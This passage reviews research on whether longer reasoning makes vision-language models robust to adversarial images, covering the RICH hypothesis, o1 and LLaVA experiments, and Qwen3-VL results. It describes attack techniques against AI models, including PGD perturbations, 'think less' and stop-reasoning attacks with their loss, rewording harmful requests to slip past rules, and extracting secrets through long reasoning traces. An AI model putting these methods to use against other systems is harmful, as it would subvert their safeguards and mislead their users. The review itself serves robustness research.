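The gains from more reasoning may also be limited, because the encoder usually processes the image once, before the reasoning starts, and writing more text doesn't change the features it produced. The language model can refer back to those features, but *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models* (Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis, 2026) found that models take in visual information early in their reasoning and then rely mostly on the text they have written. If the model misreads the image at the start, it may never correct the mistake.

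McDonald's team tested this by having a LLaVA model describe each attacked image and Claude 3.7 Sonnet choose a category from the description alone. When ordinary LLaVA wrote the descriptions, letting Claude reason more didn't improve its accuracy. For example, LLaVA described an attacked picture of an American coot (a black water bird) as an abstract picture of a person swimming, and Claude chose "seashore" whether it reasoned a little or a lot. When a very robust LLaVA model wrote the description, Claude chose the wrong bird after a little reasoning and the right one after more.

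Reasoning doesn't always help, even on unaltered images. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning lowered the average accuracy of 12 open models from 29.2% to 20.2% on a task about volume. In *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (2026), reasoning helped GPT-5 and Claude much more on problems that described a knot in symbols than on problems where they had to read a diagram.

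### OpenAI's experiments

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (January 2025) reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that more reasoning made OpenAI's o1 models harder to attack in many text tasks. They also tested o1-v, a version that accepts images, on two sets of difficult images. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs that image classifiers tend to get wrong. Attack-Bard contains images that other researchers altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot, using a perturbation budget of 16/255. The same images had fooled GPT-4V 45% of the time.

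Accuracy generally rose with more reasoning on both sets. McDonald and colleagues report that the attack success rate on Attack-Bard fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. In several of the text tasks, the rate fell almost to zero.

Even this modest gain is hard to interpret as robustness. Accuracy also rose on the unaltered versions of the Attack-Bard images, so o1-v may simply have become better at naming objects. The attackers had not adapted the images to o1-v, and Zaremba and colleagues did not vary the strength of the attack. They suggest stronger attacks on images for future research.

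They also found several cases in which more reasoning didn't help, all of them with text:

- **Ambiguous rules.** An attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked innocent, and more reasoning did little to stop this. The team thinks many of the resulting answers didn't clearly break the rules.
- **"Think less" attacks.** Some prompts made the model reason for a shorter time, which left it easier to fool. They worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
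- **"Nerd sniping".** A model sometimes got stuck in long, unproductive reasoning. At all but the lowest reasoning setting, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on typical ones.

### The RICH hypothesis

McDonald's team proposed the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) to explain the weak results on images. It holds that extra compute helps more when the content of the attacked input is closer to what the model saw in training. Reasoning can counter an attack only if the model still understands the image and can follow the instructions it was given. Adversarial training makes attacked images more familiar, so a model trained this way should gain more from reasoning than an ordinary one.

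The main test used three versions of LLaVA-1.5. One had the ordinary CLIP encoder and another had the FARE encoder, trained at 2/255. The third, Delta2, was the *Double Visual Defense* model with adversarial instruction tuning. Each model classified the 200 Attack-Bard images by choosing from 30 labels. It either gave a label's number immediately or described the image first, with up to 500 tokens in total.

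The table gives accuracy without and then with reasoning. The last two columns show the net share of wrong answers that reasoning corrected.

| Model | Unaltered (%) | Attacked (%) | Errors corrected, unaltered | Errors corrected, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 | 41% | 10% |
| FARE | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 | 25% | 22% |
| Delta2 | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 | 28% | 29% |

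Reasoning added 12.5 points for ordinary LLaVA on unaltered images but only 6.5 on attacked ones. For the robust models, it helped equally on both, as the hypothesis predicts.

The paper reports that, at its strict threshold of p < 0.01, only the robust models made statistically significant gains on attacked images. LLaVA's gain (p = 0.042) would also be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

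The hypothesis is about whether the gains differ, which needs a separate calculation. A p-value of 0.042 means that LLaVA's gain is about 2.03 standard errors from zero, so its standard error is 6.5/2.03, or 3.2 points. The same calculation gives 3.9 points for Delta2. The difference between the two gains is then

(11.0 − 6.5) ± 1.96 × √(3.2² + 3.9²) = 4.5 ± 9.9 points

This treats the two results as independent, which is only roughly true because both models were tested on the same images. Even so, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

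It also isn't clear that reasoning defended the robust models against the attack. Without reasoning, Delta2 scored 62.0% on both unaltered and attacked images, so the attack did it no measurable harm. Its 11-point gain on attacked images with reasoning is probably the same general improvement it showed on unaltered ones. The attacked images were transferred, and an attack computed directly against Delta2 would be a harder test.

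### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger size doesn't seem to help a model gain robustness from reasoning. McDonald's team gave two much larger models the same images, with all 1,000 ImageNet labels to choose from. Reasoning raised Llama 3.2 Vision 90B's accuracy from 63.5% to 68.5% on unaltered images, but only from 27.0% to 27.5% on attacked ones. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rose from 57.0% to 67.5% on unaltered images and from 13.0% to 18.0% on attacked ones.

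When the images were attacked, the gain shrank by 4.5 to 6 points in all three models without adversarial training but didn't shrink in the two robust models. This consistency across five models is better evidence for the hypothesis than any single comparison.

The team also tested InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a model trained to reason at length. They adversarially trained its encoder with FARE's method and used budget forcing to set the length of the reasoning, up to thousands of tokens per image. Longer reasoning helped the model with the robust encoder significantly, but helped the original model little. For a picture of a weevil, the robust version's reasoning contained 28 mentions of the insect's characteristic snout in 2,048 tokens. The original version's reasoning contained four mentions and concluded that the snout was absent, and its answer was incorrect.

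The most robust models may not always gain the most from reasoning. The team trained several versions of the encoder with different perturbation budgets. Versions trained with smaller budgets, such as 4/255, did better on attacked images when the model did almost no reasoning, but they improved less as it reasoned for longer. They also did worse on unaltered images. The team suggests that training had already achieved most of what reasoning could have added. Robustness may therefore help reasoning only when the encoder also keeps its ordinary abilities.

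### White-box tests without reasoning

McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks on the three LLaVA models, but here the extra compute came from a longer prompt rather than from reasoning. They asked the model for a property of an object, such as the shape of a ball, and told it to trust the prompt if it conflicted with the image. They then added a sentence that gave the correct answer, repeating it up to five times. Finally, they used PGD to make the model give a chosen wrong answer and counted the steps this took.

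| Model | Budget | No sentence | One sentence | Five sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At 16/255 the attack never succeeded against Delta2 within 100 steps. The results fit the hypothesis, since the more robust models gained more from the added text. But most of the gain came from the first sentence, which told the model the answer, and repeating it added less. Real users who ask about an image don't usually know the answer. Needing more steps is also weak protection, because an attacker with full access can run as many as they like.

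In a related test, researchers told the models to ignore text in the image. This made Delta2 harder to attack only when the researchers also wrote the start of a suitable answer for it. Without that, the instruction had little effect on any of the three models.

### Qwen3-VL and its Thinking versions

Saxena and colleagues looked at reasoning under ordinary image alterations, with no attacker. They tested Qwen3-VL at 4B and 8B in three ways: answering directly, with a chain-of-thought prompt, and in separate "Thinking" versions that reason at length. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images, the average over all 133 alterations, and the score under the worst one. (The averages for direct answers come from multiplying the published relative corruption error by the visual gain.)

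| Model | MMBench, unaltered (%) | MMBench, average (%) | MMMU-Pro, unaltered (%) | MMMU-Pro, average (%) | MMMU-Pro, worst (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, direct | 88.4 | 86.5 | 31.5 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| 4B, chain of thought | 86.9 | 84.4 | 32.1 | 30.8 | – |
| 4B Thinking | 89.3 | 87.5 | 43.5 | 41.0 | 24.4 |
| 8B, direct | 90.2 | 87.7 | 35.2 | 34.7 | 26.3 |
| 8B, chain of thought | 89.6 | 86.4 | 42.0 | 38.9 | – |
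| 8B Thinking | 91.1 | 88.1 | 50.0 | 46.2 | 26.9 |

Only the chain-of-thought rows keep the weights fixed. On altered images, the chain-of-thought prompt slightly lowered both models' MMBench scores. It also lowered the 4B model's MMMU-Pro score but raised the 8B model's by about 4 points. For both models on both benchmarks, altering the images lowered scores by more points with the prompt than without it.

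The Thinking versions do much better on MMMU-Pro, but their developers trained them differently, so the gain can't be credited to reasoning alone. In the tests by Saxena's team, they could also generate up to 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, and their words were chosen by random sampling instead of always taking the most probable one.

The Thinking versions' advantage on MMMU-Pro disappears under the worst alteration. The 8B Thinking version leads the ordinary one by 14.8 points on unaltered images, but their lowest scores are only 0.6 points apart. For both sizes, these lowest scores are close to what the ordinary versions get with no image (about 24%), so better reasoning apparently can't make up for lost visual information.

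### When the attacker targets the reasoning

The main objection to reasoning as a defence is that an attacker can plan for it. If r is the reasoning and a the answer, then

P(a | image) = Σ P(r | image) × P(a | r, image), summed over all possible r

An attack that ignores the first factor may change the model's immediate answer, but the model can still reach the right answer by reasoning. A better attack also changes the reasoning the model writes, or stops it from reasoning.

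Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Reasoning! When Multimodal LLM with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Meets Adversarial Image*, measured this with white-box PGD attacks. Their answer attack targets only the letter of the chosen option, and their rationale attack also tries to change the reasoning. The stop-reasoning attack looks for a perturbation that maximises

CE(answer, original answer) − CE(output, "The answer is.")

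where CE is cross-entropy, the usual training loss. The first term pushes the model away from its original answer, and the second pushes it to answer immediately, even though the prompt asks for reasoning. It is an image version of the "think less" attack, published about a year before OpenAI's study.

| Model and question set | No reasoning, answer attack (%) | Reasoning, answer attack (%) | Reasoning, rationale attack (%) | Reasoning, stop-reasoning attack (%) |
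|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, A-OKVQA | 0.7 | 36.2 | 21.9 | 12.0 |
| LLaVA, ScienceQA | 1.1 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 22.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, A-OKVQA | 1.5 | 18.0 | 36.8 | 10.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 13B, ScienceQA | 13.8 | 33.8 | 45.7 | 30.9 |

Reasoning appears to be a substantial defence against the answer attack. It added 35.5 points for LLaVA on A-OKVQA and 20 points for MiniGPT-4 on ScienceQA. The stop-reasoning attack removed 24.2 points of LLaVA's gain but only about 3 points of MiniGPT-4's.

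The test favours reasoning somewhat, because each model faced only questions it had answered correctly with reasoning. Without reasoning or an attack, LLaVA answered 92.2% of its A-OKVQA questions correctly and MiniGPT-4 13B answered only 42.7%. The rationale attack also did less damage to MiniGPT-4 than the simpler answer attack, so the remaining scores may reflect the difficulty of optimising the attacks rather than the models' robustness.

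A developer could block the stop-reasoning attack by forcing the model to reason for a minimum length. The attacker would then have to mislead the reasoning itself, which may not be difficult. In *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (September 2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words, with a budget of 4/255. They made a wrong answer more probable at the end of the question, before the model began reasoning. Accuracy still fell from 72.7% to 10.9% on one visual test and from 56.0% to 18.3% on another.

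Three models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B reason with lists of numbers instead of words, and they usually did even worse. On the first of those tests, they scored below 4% under attack. But replacing these numbers with zeros hardly changed their accuracy, so their results are weak evidence on whether useful reasoning protects against attacks.

Stronger closed models have the same problem with transferred images. Zhao and colleagues tested their M-Attack-V2 on OpenAI's o3, which can reason about images, and found that this ability added little robustness. o3 sometimes detected suspicious marks in the picture but still described the object the attacker had chosen.

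Longer reasoning can also create a new risk if other people can read it. Wu's team tested 12 open text models and found that the reasoning was more likely to contain material the attacker wanted, such as a secret password, as it grew longer. If each token carries a risk p, the chance of at least one leak in L tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 0.0001, the risk is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It applies to images that carry hidden instructions or are designed to extract secrets. It matters less when an attacker only wants a wrong answer about the picture.

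The missing test is a white-box attack on a model that has both a robust encoder and long reasoning, such as the robust version of InternVL 3.5. Researchers could use budget forcing to fix its reasoning at several lengths and compute a new attack for each length, using many samples of the model's reasoning so that the attack doesn't depend on a single sample. If accuracy under attack still rose with length, and rose more than accuracy on unaltered images, the reasoning itself would be adding robustness.
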